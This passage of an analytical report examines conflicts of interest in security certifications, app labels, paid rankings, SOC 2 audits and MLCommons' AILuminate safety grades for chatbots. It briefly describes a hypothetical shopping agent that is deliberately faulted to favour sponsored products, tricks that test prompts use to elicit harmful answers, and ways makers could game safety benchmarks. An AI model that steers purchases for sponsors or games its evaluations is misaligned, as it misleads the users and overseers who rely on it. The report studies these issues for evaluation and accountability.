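| 1 and 4 | Yes | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 18 | 5 |
| 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 | 5 |
| 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 | 2 |

All six scanners certified a shop that still had serious flaws, including sending customers' login details without encryption. Scanners 1 and 4 share a row because Scanner 4 used Scanner 1's system, so a shop could pay either $495 or six times that for the same scan.

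The last column comes closest to separating leniency from lack of skill. All six scanners detected that anyone on the internet could reach the shop's database, which should have meant automatic failure, but only Scanners 2 and 5 failed the shop for it. Lack of skill can't explain why the other four didn't. Rahaman and colleagues point to the usual incentive to keep paying customers happy, but they didn't vary who paid, so the scanners could also have waived these flaws because of a careless severity setting.

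The missed flaws mostly suggest a lack of skill rather than leniency. Eight were in the shop's own web pages, such as a login form that let an attacker send commands to the database. Scanner 2 found two of the eight and the others found none. The researchers also tried four general website scanners, whose makers have no reason to be lenient because the scanners do not issue certificates, on seven flaws that the PCI scanners had missed. Two of the four found one flaw each and the other two found nothing. The PCI scans were also extensive, sending the shop between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests.

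The researchers then ran a gentler set of 17 tests on 1,203 live websites that took card payments. At least one flaw that should have stopped a site from passing appeared on 86% of them, and 43% had two or more. Rahaman and colleagues assumed that most of these sites had passed a scan, because their banks require it, but could not confirm this. The banks might also have failed to read the reports. The most common flaw, on 63% of sites, was loading scripts from elsewhere without checking that nobody had altered them. Only one of the six scanners had flagged this in the test shop, so a site with the flaw could pass most scans without cheating.

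When the researchers shared their results, a member of the Council replied that some flaws are hard to test without disrupting a live site, and that the Council's own tests leave out flaws with a severity score below 4 out of 10. The first point is reasonable, but the second could apply to only one of the 29 planted flaws. The Council also said it regularly warned or removed scanning companies based on feedback from their customers. Those customers are the shops, which have little reason to complain about a scan that passed them too easily.

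### Card terminals and the laboratories that manufacturers choose

British shoppers type their PINs into card terminals that are supposed to resist tampering. *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities* describes how Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson bought two of the most popular models on eBay and tapped the connection between the terminal and the card. The card's details and the PIN travelled along it unencrypted, and they were enough to make a fake magnetic-strip card that would work in cash machines abroad. According to ITPro's *Chip and PIN terminals hacked*, such an attack should have cost $25,000, but the researchers needed only a bent paperclip, a needle and some wire.

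Visa had approved both terminals. APACS, the British banks' payments association, had also approved one of them, the Ingenico i3300, as "evaluated" under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying product security. Under that scheme the manufacturer chooses and pays a licensed laboratory, and a government body decides on the certificate after reading the laboratory's report. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012) found in *How Certification Systems Fail* that no government body had been involved with the i3300. APACS had relied on a secret report from a laboratory it would not name. The public therefore couldn't check the laboratory's work, and it is hard to see how anyone could have revoked its licence.

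The terminal never fully went through the Common Criteria, so it is a poor test of them, but it is a good example of an industry group's conflict of interest. The banks had issued cards that did not encrypt the PIN, and cards with encryption cost more. A finding that the terminals were unsafe would have put pressure on APACS's members to pay for better ones. After the researchers reported the attack, APACS did not withdraw its approval, and the banking industry argued that cardholders would come to no harm. Drimer and colleagues strongly disagreed and said that criminals were already using tampered terminals.

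The full scheme also has a funding tie. Murdoch and colleagues argue that manufacturers want a laboratory that asks few questions and works fast. The threat of losing its licence is supposed to keep a laboratory strict, but they knew of no laboratory that had lost one, and strict laboratories had complained to them of losing business. These are reports from people who know the industry, and this work did not measure how often laboratories with different payers miss the same fault.

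A certificate can also mislead when the laboratory has done its job. The IBM 4758, a device that banks used to protect encryption keys, earned the highest level under FIPS 140, another security standard. Its hardware had layers of tamper-detecting mesh and X-ray detectors, but the evaluation did not cover the software that enforced the banks' rules about keys. Researchers found that an attacker could have the device make two short keys and work out both by brute force, which took two days in 2001. The attacker could then join them into one long key that the device accepted, and use it to extract the other keys. A certificate for an AI model could have the same gap if the shopping software around the model chose the products.

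An inaccurate certificate can harm people who had no say in it. Murdoch and colleagues describe banks that cited certification in disputes with customers over missing money but frequently withheld the reports behind it. Banks already hold customers responsible for what their AI agents do, so a bank could use an agent's certificate as evidence against a customer who trusted it.

### App privacy labels that nobody certifies

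Google has required Android developers to fill in a "Data safety" label since 2022, stating what data their apps collect and share. Developers write the label themselves and Google does not vouch for it, although it looks like a rating. Tests of these labels therefore show how accurate makers' statements are when no rater checks them.

In *See No Evil*, a study for the Mozilla Foundation, Stopper and Caltrider (2023) compared the labels of 40 of the most popular apps with the apps' privacy policies. They graded 16 apps "Poor", 15 "Needs Improvement" and 6 "OK", and left 3 ungraded. Twitter's policy, for example, described sharing personal data with advertisers, but its label did not mention this.

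Slashdot's *Data Privacy Labels for Most Top Apps in Google Play Store* reported Google's response that the study confused company-wide privacy policies with labels for a single app and that its grades were arbitrary. The objection has some merit. Minecraft, which was graded "Poor", linked only to Microsoft's general privacy statement, so some of the mismatches between its label and that statement could concern other Microsoft products. Google's rules also allow developers to leave out data that they pass to "service providers", so an incomplete label can still comply with the rules.

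Larger studies find the same kind of mismatch, but the reported rate depends heavily on how mismatches are counted. *Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun and Bello, 2026) used a language model to read the policies of 6,051 apps and found at least one mismatch in over 90% of them. It checked 28 items per app, covering the collection and sharing of 14 kinds of data. If the model misread just 5% of these items at random, about three-quarters of consistent apps would seem to have a mismatch. The share of individual disclosures that disagreed, about a third, is more informative. *PrivPRISM* (Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues, 2026) found discrepancies in 53% of 7,770 popular games and 61% of 1,711 other apps.

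A label and a policy can also agree and both be wrong, so it is better to test what the app does. Silva and colleagues compared the games' labels with their code. The labels covered only 36.4% of the places where a game could request sensitive data, and the policies covered 66.8%. However, an app may never run some of that code. *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here* (Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by running nearly 5,000 apps and observing them. According to Silva and colleagues, 81% misrepresented their data practices. The *Washington Post* found a similar problem with Apple's labels in 2021, when many of the iPhone apps it checked shared more than they disclosed, according to TechSpot's *Mozilla harshly criticizes Google's Play Store privacy labels in new study*.

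Developers gain from looking careful with data, but many of the errors in their privacy labels may be honest. *Unpacking Privacy Labels* (Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) studied 1.1 million apps and found that developers over-reported data collection as well as under-reported it. Developers gain nothing by reporting collection that doesn't happen, so confusion must explain some of the errors. *Do Android App Developers Accurately Report Collection of Privacy-Related Data?* (2024) compared the labels of 20 popular apps with their code. Silva and colleagues report that this line of work attributes the errors to Google's abstract definitions and a lack of tools that show developers what their own apps collect.

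### The App Defense Alliance

An Android app can also earn an "Independent security review" badge, which appears in the Data safety section beside the developer's own statements. The App Defense Alliance runs the badge scheme. Google and the security companies ESET, Lookout and Zimperium launched the Alliance in 2019 to fight malicious apps, according to Tom's Guide's *Play Store adds new badge*. The Alliance now governs the scheme's security standard under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared technology projects, according to NowSecure's *Google MASA certification from an ADA authorized Lab*.

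The developer decides whether to seek a review and buys it from an authorised laboratory. NowSecure, one of the laboratories, says that Google selected it. Google also helped to found the Alliance and displays the badge in its own app shop, which benefits if people trust apps. The laboratories depend on developers for fees and on Google for permission to work. Their dependence on Google could keep them strict if Google wanted the badge to be reliable, or make them lenient if it mainly wanted more apps to carry the badge.

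NowSecure also offers to help developers through the whole process, from the first scan to a certified listing. This probably makes apps safer, since developers who fail learn what to fix. But the laboratory then judges work it helped with, and users who see the badge can't tell whether the app passed on the first try or after several rounds of help.

Google (2023) cautions that meeting baseline security standards does not mean a product has no vulnerabilities. In the same announcement, it began highlighting the badge on VPN apps, which are supposed to keep users' internet traffic private. Such apps clearly need some kind of check. The Hacker News' *App Security* reported in July 2026 that researchers had tested 281 popular free VPN apps from Google's app store and found that many leaked traffic or sent it unencrypted.

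An independent retest could also check whether the badge is useful by comparing apps that have it with apps that don't, if it included enough of both. Suppose 20 of the tested apps had the badge and 40% of the others had a fault. If badged apps were just as likely to be faulty, four or fewer of the 20 would have a fault about 5% of the time, so the badge would need a result at least that good to look useful. Even then, the difference might arise because careful developers are more willing to pay for a review. The badge would then still help buyers find better apps, regardless of how many faults the laboratories had caught.

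### Planting faults in a shopping agent

Rahaman and colleagues' method would suit AI agents well. A researcher could build a shopping agent that sometimes buys a sponsored television when an identical one is half the price, submit it for several ratings, and read the reports. Because the researcher built the agent, they would know its true fault rate, which is hard to establish for a commercial agent.

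The test would have to allow for how rarely the fault appears. If the agent overpays on one purchase in ten, a rater that watches 15 purchases has a 79% chance of seeing it happen. If the agent overpays on 3% of purchases, the chance falls to 37%, and the rater would need to watch about 150 purchases to reach 99%. A rater that missed the rarer fault after 15 purchases might be honest and competent but charge too little to test more, so the price of the rating would be the first thing to check.

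To test whether money influences a rating, a researcher could send the same faulty agent to the same rater twice, once as a paying customer and once through a retailer that was paying for the test. The rater's contract might be an obstacle. Some PCI scanning companies forbade customers to publish any test of their service, so Rahaman and colleagues identified the scanners by number instead of by name.

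## Court and regulator records on paid rankings, disputed tests and weak audits

A retest can show that a rating is wrong but seldom why. Lawsuits and official investigations sometimes reveal the reason, because they bring out emails, contracts and sworn statements that a rater would not normally publish. An email offering a company first place for a price is better evidence of motive than a comparison of advertisers' ratings with those of non-advertisers.

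Court and regulator records can't show how common the conduct is, because they cover only the cases that somebody caught. Five cases imply about 50 dishonest raters if regulators catch one in ten, but 5,000 if they catch one in a thousand. The records also lean towards deliberate misconduct, since the sincere bias that Moore and colleagues found in auditors leaves no incriminating emails. A complaint gives only one side's account, which a settlement usually leaves untested.

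### LendEDU and the price of first place

In February 2020 the FTC alleged that LendEDU, a US website that compared companies offering student loans, credit cards and other financial products, had been selling its star ratings, numbered ranks and places in its interest rate tables. The site, which started in 2014, often called this content "objective" and "unbiased" and told readers that advertisers' payments did not affect it, according to the FTC's *LendEDU; Analysis To Aid Public Comment* (2020).

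The blog post *FTC Finalizes Settlement in LendEDU Case Related to Deceptive Rankings* reproduces the part of the complaint that describes the sales. Lenders that refinanced student loans paid LendEDU for each click:

- One lender had slipped from first place to third. LendEDU's chief executive asked for $9.50 a click to put it back on top, and they agreed on $8.50. LendEDU later asked for $16 to keep it there, and the lender agreed to pay $15.
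- A second lender paid $16 a click to move from fourth place to third. Its contract promised a rank "no lower than position 3".
- A third lender, which had earlier paid for third place, paid more to be second.
- A fourth had been second for several months. When it refused to pay more, LendEDU dropped it to fifth or lower.

In the credit rating model of Bolton and colleagues, the rated company has power over the rater because it can take its fee elsewhere. At LendEDU, the rater pressured the companies instead, and a lender with good loans might have had to pay for a rank it already deserved. Numbered ranks make this pressure easier to apply than letter grades do, because only one company can be first.

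The case also weakens the idea that ranked companies will police one another. LendEDU repeatedly told lenders that they could pay for placement, so the lenders knew their rivals could too, and some responded by paying.

The FTC also accused LendEDU of using fake customer reviews. The review site Trustpilot carried 126 reviews of LendEDU, and in its complaint the FTC attributed 111 of them, all with five stars, to employees or their families, friends and associates. One reviewer who was presented as a high school student ran the company's pension plan. Only 11 of the reviewers' email addresses matched addresses entered by users of LendEDU's loan comparison tool.

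LendEDU and three of its executives agreed to pay $350,000, about what 23,000 clicks would have earned at $15 each. The order became final on 26 May 2020, according to *In the Matter of LendEDU* in Deceptive Patterns' database of enforcement cases. For 20 years, it forbids the company and the executives to misrepresent how objective their rankings are or how payment affects those rankings. A lawyer interviewed for MLex's *Push for tough penalties by Chopra, Slaughter pays off in LendEDU case* called winning any money "a big deal", which suggests that similar cases often ended without a payment.

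The order does not forbid LendEDU from selling places in its rankings, as long as it tells readers that payment affects them. Cain's experiments on disclosure give some reason to doubt that remedy.

### The 2024 rule on reviews

The FTC brought the LendEDU case under its general ban on deception, but recovering money under that ban is slow. The agency usually has to win an administrative order first, then prove fraud or dishonesty in a separate court case. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled out a quicker route. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), which took effect that October, lets the agency seek compensation for consumers in a single case. The agency can also seek civil penalties from businesses that knew, or should have known, they were breaking the rule. The maximum was $53,088 per violation in 2025, according to Venable's *FTC Signals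 Heightened Enforcement of New Consumer Review Rule* (2025).

Most of the rule concerns fake, bought or suppressed customer reviews, but under one clause a business may not "materially misrepresent" that a website or organisation it controls, owns or operates gives independent reviews of a category of products that includes its own. The clause excludes customer reviews. It covers seals and badges because the FTC had already dealt with companies that invented an independent-sounding seal and awarded it to themselves.

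Retailers and trade groups objected that the first draft of the clause could outlaw customer reviews on a shop's own website, or honest product tests by a company that openly disclosed its interest. The FTC narrowed the clause to false claims of independence. It refused to limit the clause to organisations whose core service is reviewing, because that would have exempted companies that mainly sell something else and give themselves a badge.

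If one maker of shopping agents set up an "independent" institute that gave the maker's own agent an A, it would plainly break the rule. The association of ten makers is a harder case for two reasons:

- **Control.** No member controls the association alone, and the rule doesn't say whether ten businesses can control an organisation together. The FTC does explain that "independent" means that the reviews don't come from a business offering any of the products reviewed. Grades from a board that the ten makers elect arguably fail that test.
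- **Whose products.** The association might count as a business because it sells services, but it sells no agents, and the clause covers only raters that review their own products or their owners'. The FTC might therefore have to pursue the members, or use its general ban on deception against the association.

Either way, the association could avoid the problem by not calling itself independent. If it said prominently that the makers fund and govern it, its grades would not break this clause, however lenient they were. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) tells sites that rank products to disclose clearly if a manufacturer or seller controls them. Under the rule, an online disclosure isn't clear if readers have to click a link or hover over an icon to see it, so a note on an "About us" page would not be enough. A disclosure also doesn't excuse an outright false claim of independence.

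The clause would probably not have covered LendEDU's paid rankings, because LendEDU ranked other companies' loans and no lender controlled it. The rule would have covered its fake customer reviews. The clause would probably not cover a review site that sold ranks to makers of AI agents either, and the FTC would have to rely on the slower general law.

Enforcement has concentrated on customer reviews and testimonials. By December 2025, according to DLA Piper (2025), the FTC had alleged a breach of its Consumer Reviews Rule in one case, against Growth Cave, some of whose testimonials came from people who hid that they worked there. It had also sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* describes two cases from 2026, a settlement with the supplement seller TruHeight and a complaint against a home repair company over fake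 five-star reviews. None of the conduct in these reports involves a rater that a seller secretly controlled, so the clause on such raters, which matters most for industry groups, seems to be untested.

In the largest recent settlement, the clothing retailer Shein agreed on 24 November 2026 to pay $100 million over several deceptions alleged by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*). One was a claim that its suppliers earned above-average ratings on child and forced labour standards. Shein must not make deceptive claims about supplier audits or suppress negative reviews. It did not admit liability and disputes parts of the FTC's account.

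### NSS Labs and the makers it tested

On 18 September 2018 the testing company NSS Labs brought an antitrust suit against three makers of security software, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET, and against the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO). NSS Labs complained that the companies it tested were trying to control how it worked. AMTSO, a non-profit founded in 2008, aims to improve tests of security software. According to SecurityWeek's *Simmering Tensions in the Antivirus World Erupt Again*, its 51 members included the three makers, most of their large competitors and NSS Labs.

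AMTSO had adopted its first testing standard that May, and 20 security vendors had worked on it together, according to MSSP Alert's *NSS Labs Sues CrowdStrike, ESET, Symantec Claiming Security Testing Conspiracy*. NSS Labs opposed the standard and alleged that the makers would let only testers who followed it test their products. It also alleged that they threatened not to do business with testers who voted against the standard, according to Competition Policy International's *NSS Labs Files Antitrust Suit Against Multiple Cybersecurity Vendors*. NSS Labs said in a statement that some makers knew they were failing to protect consumers, according to the copy amico81 posted to a security forum in *NSS Labs filed an antitrust suit against CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET*.

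Symantec argued in court that the complaint did not state a legal claim, meaning that the conduct NSS Labs described would not break the law even if it had happened. There is also a reasonable case for a shared standard, since a careless test can damage a good product and AMTSO was open to testers, academics and publications as well as makers. NSS Labs also had its own interest in the case, because the injury it alleged was its own loss of business.

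The court granted Symantec's motion to dismiss, according to Wilson Sonsini (2019), Symantec's law firm. NSS Labs dropped the case without prejudice on 3 December 2019, nearly 15 months after filing it, and so kept the right to sue again. NSS Labs (2019) still said that it had found evidence of a conspiracy when it filed. No court decided whether the makers had made the threats, so the case is weak evidence that they did.

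Any maker may decline to work with a tester it considers unfair, but antitrust law is mainly concerned with makers agreeing to do so together. If one of a tester's ten equal clients leaves, the tester loses 10% of its income and can still publish a comparison of the other nine products. If all ten agree to leave, it loses all its income and can no longer publish the comparison. Outsiders find it hard to tell such an agreement from ten separate decisions, especially when all ten makers belong to the body that wrote the standard.

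A membership tie can therefore affect raters outside the industry group. The association of ten might never grade an agent itself, but it could require its members to cooperate only with testers who announce their tasks in advance. The testers would remain formally independent, but the makers would have time to prepare. Makers of AI agents also have more power over testers than makers of antivirus software do. A tester can often buy a copy of an antivirus program, but most agents run on their makers' servers, and a maker can close a tester's account.

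### SOC 2 reports and Delve

Software companies often show business customers a SOC 2 report, which is an accounting firm's opinion on the company's controls for protecting data. A "Type I" report covers only the design of those controls at one date, while a "Type II" report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. The company chooses and pays the auditor, which makes this a vendor-pays model. Sulat's *The $300 million compliance factory that certified nothing* argues that almost nobody reads the reports, which can run to 80 pages. If that is right, a SOC 2 report works much like a badge, since most customers see only that the company has one.

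Delve, a start-up worth $300 million, sold software that promised to get companies through these audits in days instead of the usual six to twelve months. Customers paid as little as $6,000 to $15,000 for a package that also covered other standards, according to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*. In *Delve* (March 2026), an anonymous writer called DeepDelver accused the company of producing fake evidence, skipping major requirements and writing auditors' conclusions for them. DeepDelver also described the supposedly US-based firms that signed the reports as certification mills in India that approved whatever they received.

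The accusations drew on a spreadsheet leaked in late 2025 that linked to hundreds of confidential draft reports. Of 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 were nearly identical and shared the same typing error, according to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported that Delve attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the claims "falsified" and "AI-generated", according to Infinity Compliance.

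Delve's template explanation fits the typing error well, since anyone who copies a template copies its mistakes. But templates can't explain conclusions filled in before an auditor had examined the evidence, which Captain Compliance says the leaked drafts contained. The auditors' findings would be a better test of Delve's explanation than the reports' wording. If only 2% of honest Type II audits found a failed control, the chance that all 259 Type II reports in the leak would be clean is about 0.5%. If nearly all of them were clean, templates would not be a plausible explanation.

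DevelopmentCorporate's *The Delve Whistleblower Files* reported that a Delve employee gave DeepDelver internal screenshots and videos on 28 March. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, cut ties with the company, and a class action followed, according to WeMoral. Some customers announced they were moving to competitors. Inc. listed the AI company Lovable among them, but Infinity Compliance reported that Lovable said it wasn't a customer.

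These are still allegations. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, Oliver took them seriously because they were specific, but said he had not verified them. Several of the published accounts also come from companies that sell compliance services and gain if buyers distrust a cheap competitor.

The structure of the business was a concern whether or not the allegations are true. SOC 2 auditors ordinarily depend on many clients. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports the whistleblower's allegation that Delve steered its customers to particular audit firms. An auditor that gets most of its work through one platform in effect has a single very large client, and so is more tempted to be lenient. Low prices are also a warning sign, as they were in Gujarat, but software can make evidence cheaper to collect, so a low price alone doesn't show that an auditor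 skipped the work.

Customers might be victims of such a scheme or willing participants. A start-up that wants to close a sale next week has reason to prefer the quickest auditor, which is the adverse selection that Edelman found among privacy seals. IANS warns that companies that relied on flawed reports may be liable, even if they acted in good faith. Even a sound SOC 2 report on the maker of a shopping agent would mostly cover how the maker protects data, and would not show whether the agent chooses the sponsored television.

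### Who noticed, how long it took and what it cost

| Case | Decision in dispute | Who raised it | Time taken | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LendEDU | Order of the ranking, star ratings, which companies to list | FTC; lenders already knew | Site began in 2014, complaint in February 2020 | $350,000 and a 20-year order |
| NSS Labs | Which testers could test, and by what rules | The tester | About four months from the standard to the lawsuit | None; NSS Labs dropped the case |
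| Delve | Whether auditors reached their own conclusions | An anonymous writer with leaked drafts, later reportedly an employee | A few months from the leak to publication | Lost its backer and some customers; class action |

The people who relied on the ratings uncovered none of these disputes. A student who took out a loan through LendEDU could not see that the lender had paid $15 a click for its rank. The evidence came from industry insiders or leaked documents, which suggests that shoppers' complaints will reveal little about who influences the grades of AI agents.

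Regulators were also slow to act. The FTC filed its complaint against LendEDU up to six years after the first sale of a rank, and brought its case against TRUSTe eight years after the first missed check. A maker that replaces its agent every three months would go through 24 versions in six years.

Penalties can still deter a rater, but how much depends on what else it has to lose. In the starting case of the honesty condition, inflating a grade pays if the chance of exposure is below 6.7%. Adding a $350,000 penalty like LendEDU's would lower that threshold only to 4.8%. For a new rater whose future business is worth $100,000 instead of $900,000, the same penalty would lower the threshold from 60% to 13%.

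Fines do most to discipline raters with little reputation to lose, but those raters are also the most likely to be unable to pay, or to close and reopen under another name. The LendEDU order partly addressed this problem by making the three executives liable for the $350,000 along with the company.

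## AILuminate, an industry association's grades for its members' AI systems

AILuminate, a set of safety grades for chatbots that the association MLCommons released in December 2024, is the closest existing example of an industry group grading its own members' AI products. The test measures how often a chatbot gives a harmful answer to someone who asks for one, such as instructions for making a bomb. MLCommons has published most of its method, so an outsider can trace a grade from the first question to the final label and see where the graded companies had a say.

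### MLCommons and the authors of the test

MLCommons began in 2020 and grew out of MLPerf, a project that measures how fast computers run AI. SiliconANGLE's *MLCommons releases new AILuminate benchmark for measuring AI model safety* (2024) described it as an industry consortium backed by several dozen technology firms. MLCommons is a nonprofit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, the category for trade associations rather than charities. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the test, says the MLCommons board balances academia, small companies and large companies.

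Sponsors help pay for AILuminate, and MLCommons writes that it "would not be possible" without them. Companies that sponsored the first version could also choose to have their own systems graded, so a company could be both a funder and a member of the group that rated it.

A working group that anyone could join designed the test, deciding by consensus on matters such as which hazards to cover. Consensus stops one company from forcing a choice through, but it can let one company block a choice it dislikes. Participants included staff from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, as well as from universities, government laboratories and nonprofits. MLCommons' main partner, the AI Verify Foundation, belongs to a Singaporean government agency.

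The paper has about 100 authors. Of the 22 main ones, three worked for companies whose chatbots AILuminate graded, two at Meta and one at Google DeepMind, and five worked for MLCommons. The rest came from universities, small firms and companies such as Nvidia, Qualcomm and Sony. Peter Mattson, the founder and president of MLCommons, chaired the group with two academics and listed Google, which MLCommons rated, as an employer. No author listed Anthropic, Microsoft or OpenAI as an employer.

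### From a prompt to a percentage

The test starts from a written standard that covers 12 hazards:

- **Physical:** violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and weapons of mass harm.
- **Non-physical:** non-violent crimes, hate, defamation, privacy and intellectual property.
- **Dependent on context:** sexual content and specialised advice.

For each hazard, the standard distinguishes acceptable answers from violations. A chatbot may describe a crime, for example, but may not help someone commit it. Medical, legal, financial or electoral advice passes if the answer warns that it may be unreliable and suggests seeing a professional. Human graders are told not to check whether such advice is correct, so an answer that recommends a bad investment could pass if it includes the warning and the suggestion.

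Three outside suppliers wrote the test prompts. MLCommons chose the suppliers from more than 25 candidates, and the six people who scored the proposals did not manage the selection. The 24,000 English prompts are split evenly between a practice set and a hidden official set, each with 1,000 prompts per hazard. Some imitate a naive user who asks outright for something harmful, and others imitate a user who knows a few tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher.

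A group of AI models then judges whether each of the chatbot's 12,000 official answers breaks the standard. MLCommons trained some of these evaluators on answers that people had labelled, with three people voting on each. Ghosh and colleagues used several models because a single one might favour systems from its own developer. The candidates included safety filters made by Meta, Google and Nvidia. MLCommons keeps the final selection secret because a chatbot maker that had the evaluators could use them to block every answer they would mark down. The secrecy is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the evaluators favour any company.

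### How the reference system moves a grade

The share of a chatbot's answers that break the standard is its violation rate. Except at the very top of the scale, the grade depends on how this compares with the rate of a reference system:

ratio = chatbot's violation rate ÷ reference system's violation rate

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of answers break the standard, or 12 in 12,000 |
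| Very Good | Ratio of 0.5 or less |
| Good | Ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | Ratio from 1.5 to just under 3 |
| Poor | Ratio of 3 or more |

MLCommons sets the reference using the openly available models it tests that have fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It takes the two with the lowest violation rates and uses the higher rate. At least two of these models are therefore always graded Good or better, however unsafe the whole field is.

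Suppose a chatbot breaks the standard in 0.9% of its answers. Its grade can take any of four values while its behaviour stays the same:

| Small open models tested, by violation rate | Reference rate | Ratio | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4%, 1.0%, 1.8% | 1.0% | 0.9 | Good |
| The best one drops out, leaving 1.0% and 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.5 | Very Good |
| A new one joins the original three at 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.8 | Fair |
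| Two new ones join the original three at 0.2% and 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.0 | Poor |

Companies that release small models therefore influence everyone's grades. A company that kept its safest small model out of the test could improve its flagship's grade, though there is no evidence that any company has done this. In the first English results, Google's small model Gemma 2 9b earned a Very Good, so it can't have set the reference rate, and a small model from Meta, Microsoft or Mistral probably did.

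A relative scale has two advantages. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time, which would raise the standard for everyone, and the scale avoids having somebody decide how many harmful answers are acceptable. But it also means that the industry's current products define acceptable safety. The MLCommons FAQ describes "Good" as a competitive level of safety in one place and as the minimum acceptable level in another. These are different claims, because an industry's systems could all be competitive with one another and still not be acceptably safe.

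The evaluators' mistakes also affect the ratio. MLCommons tuned them to miss as few harmful answers as possible, so they raise many false alarms. Ghosh and colleagues argue that the effect on grades is much smaller because the reference system has the same bias, but equal errors don't cancel in a ratio as they would in a difference. Suppose the evaluators wrongly flag 1% of harmless answers, the reference system's true violation rate is 1%, and a safer chatbot's is 0.3%. The true ratio is 0.3, which is Very Good, but the measured rates are about 2.0% and 1.3%, which gives 0.65, or Good. A chatbot with a true rate of 3% should get Poor, but its measured ratio is about 2, which is Fair. False alarms push every grade towards Good, so the worst systems look safer than they are and the best look less safe.

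Chance has little effect on the overall grade, which is based on 12,000 prompts. It has more effect on the separate grades that MLCommons publishes for each hazard, which are based on 1,000 prompts each. If a system and its reference system both broke the standard 1% of the time, chance alone would put the system's grade for a hazard above or below Good more than a quarter of the time.

### Which systems MLCommons graded

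According to Ghosh and colleagues, MLCommons chose systems for the first set of results in four ways. It included the four vendors it considered of greatest public interest (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI). It added Mistral because AILuminate was going to have a French version. Sponsors could choose to be included. MLCommons also added OLMo, an older open model from a nonprofit, as a control to show how hard the test is. It worked with the vendors to pick a leading model and a cheaper or more accessible one from each, so the companies had a say in which of their products it graded.

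MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* listed English grades for 15 systems in September 2025, and the grades match those SiliconANGLE reported at the launch. All 15 systems date from 2024. The table groups them by whether MLCommons lists the maker as part of the working group.

| Maker | In the working group | English grades |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Very Good, Very Good |
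| Google | Yes | Very Good, Good |
| Microsoft | Yes | Very Good, Good |
| Meta | Yes | Good, Good |
| OpenAI | Yes | Good, Good |
| Mistral | No | Good, Good with a moderation filter; Fair, Fair without it |
| Allen Institute for AI (OLMo) | No | Poor |

All ten systems from companies in the working group got Good or better, compared with two of the five others. If ties to the group and grades were unrelated, all three low grades would fall on outside companies' systems only about 2% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence, because the three low grades came from only two makers, and MLCommons picked OLMo because it was old and less tuned for safety. Without OLMo, the comparison is between five companies in the group and one outside it, which would come last by chance one time in six. Mistral's own filter also raised both of its models from Fair to Good, so their low grades seem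 to reflect how Mistral set them up.

Other details also count against simple favouritism. Companies with no employees among the authors did at least as well as those with some. Anthropic, which had none, earned the best pair of grades, while Google and Meta earned one Very Good and three Goods between them. On the French test, MLCommons gave Mistral's filtered model a Very Good and models from Google and Microsoft a Good, according to a results page whose introduction still mentions English. That comparison covers only three systems, and Mistral may simply be better at French.

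The grades can't be sorted reliably by sponsor, because Ghosh and colleagues don't say which companies entered models as sponsors. Microsoft probably did, since it was not among the four main vendors and its models were neither the French choice nor the control. With at most one identifiable sponsor, comparing sponsors' grades with the others would be meaningless.

### Systems without a public grade

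The French page also has an "Opt Out" section, which lists three systems from xAI, Tencent and Nvidia that met the requirements for inclusion. They have no published grade because their makers either prohibited testing or asked MLCommons to omit the results. Nvidia belongs to the working group, and the paper's first author worked there.

The page doesn't identify which makers refused the test and which asked for a system to be left out. The distinction matters because a maker that withdraws after seeing a poor result is hiding a bad report, as issuers do in the credit rating model of Bolton and colleagues. When MLCommons announced its 2025 benchmarking policy, it said it aimed to give developers a practice test and advance notice before including their systems. The online practice test uses the same secret evaluators as the official one and closely approximates its result. A maker could therefore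 learn its likely grade privately before deciding whether to appear. If the makers of the three lowest-graded English systems had withdrawn, the list would have shown 12 out of 12 systems with Good or better, instead of 12 out of 15.

Naming the absent companies is a useful protection because buyers can only be suspicious of a missing grade, as in Lizzeri's model, if they know it is missing. The three companies may have had innocent reasons, such as standard terms that prohibit anyone from publishing tests of their services, so their absence is not evidence that their systems are unsafe.

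Many other results are anonymous. MLCommons counted 109 benchmarked models across all its tests in May 2026, but in the trial version of its Chinese test it identified the 15 systems only by number. It rated three Very Good, ten Good and two Fair. MLCommons also removed the names from its draft test of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules, and limited that test to openly available models. Anonymity is fair to makers while a test may still contain mistakes, but buyers can't use anonymous results.

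### Protections and their limits

AILuminate has strong safeguards against makers who try to game it. The official prompts are secret, and MLCommons keeps reserve prompts that it can swap in to detect whether a model has learned the old ones. Makers can't take the official test on demand, so they can't keep repeating it until they get a better grade by chance. A maker that advertises a grade may not change the model or its safety features afterwards. Breaking the rules, even by accident, can lead to a permanent ban.

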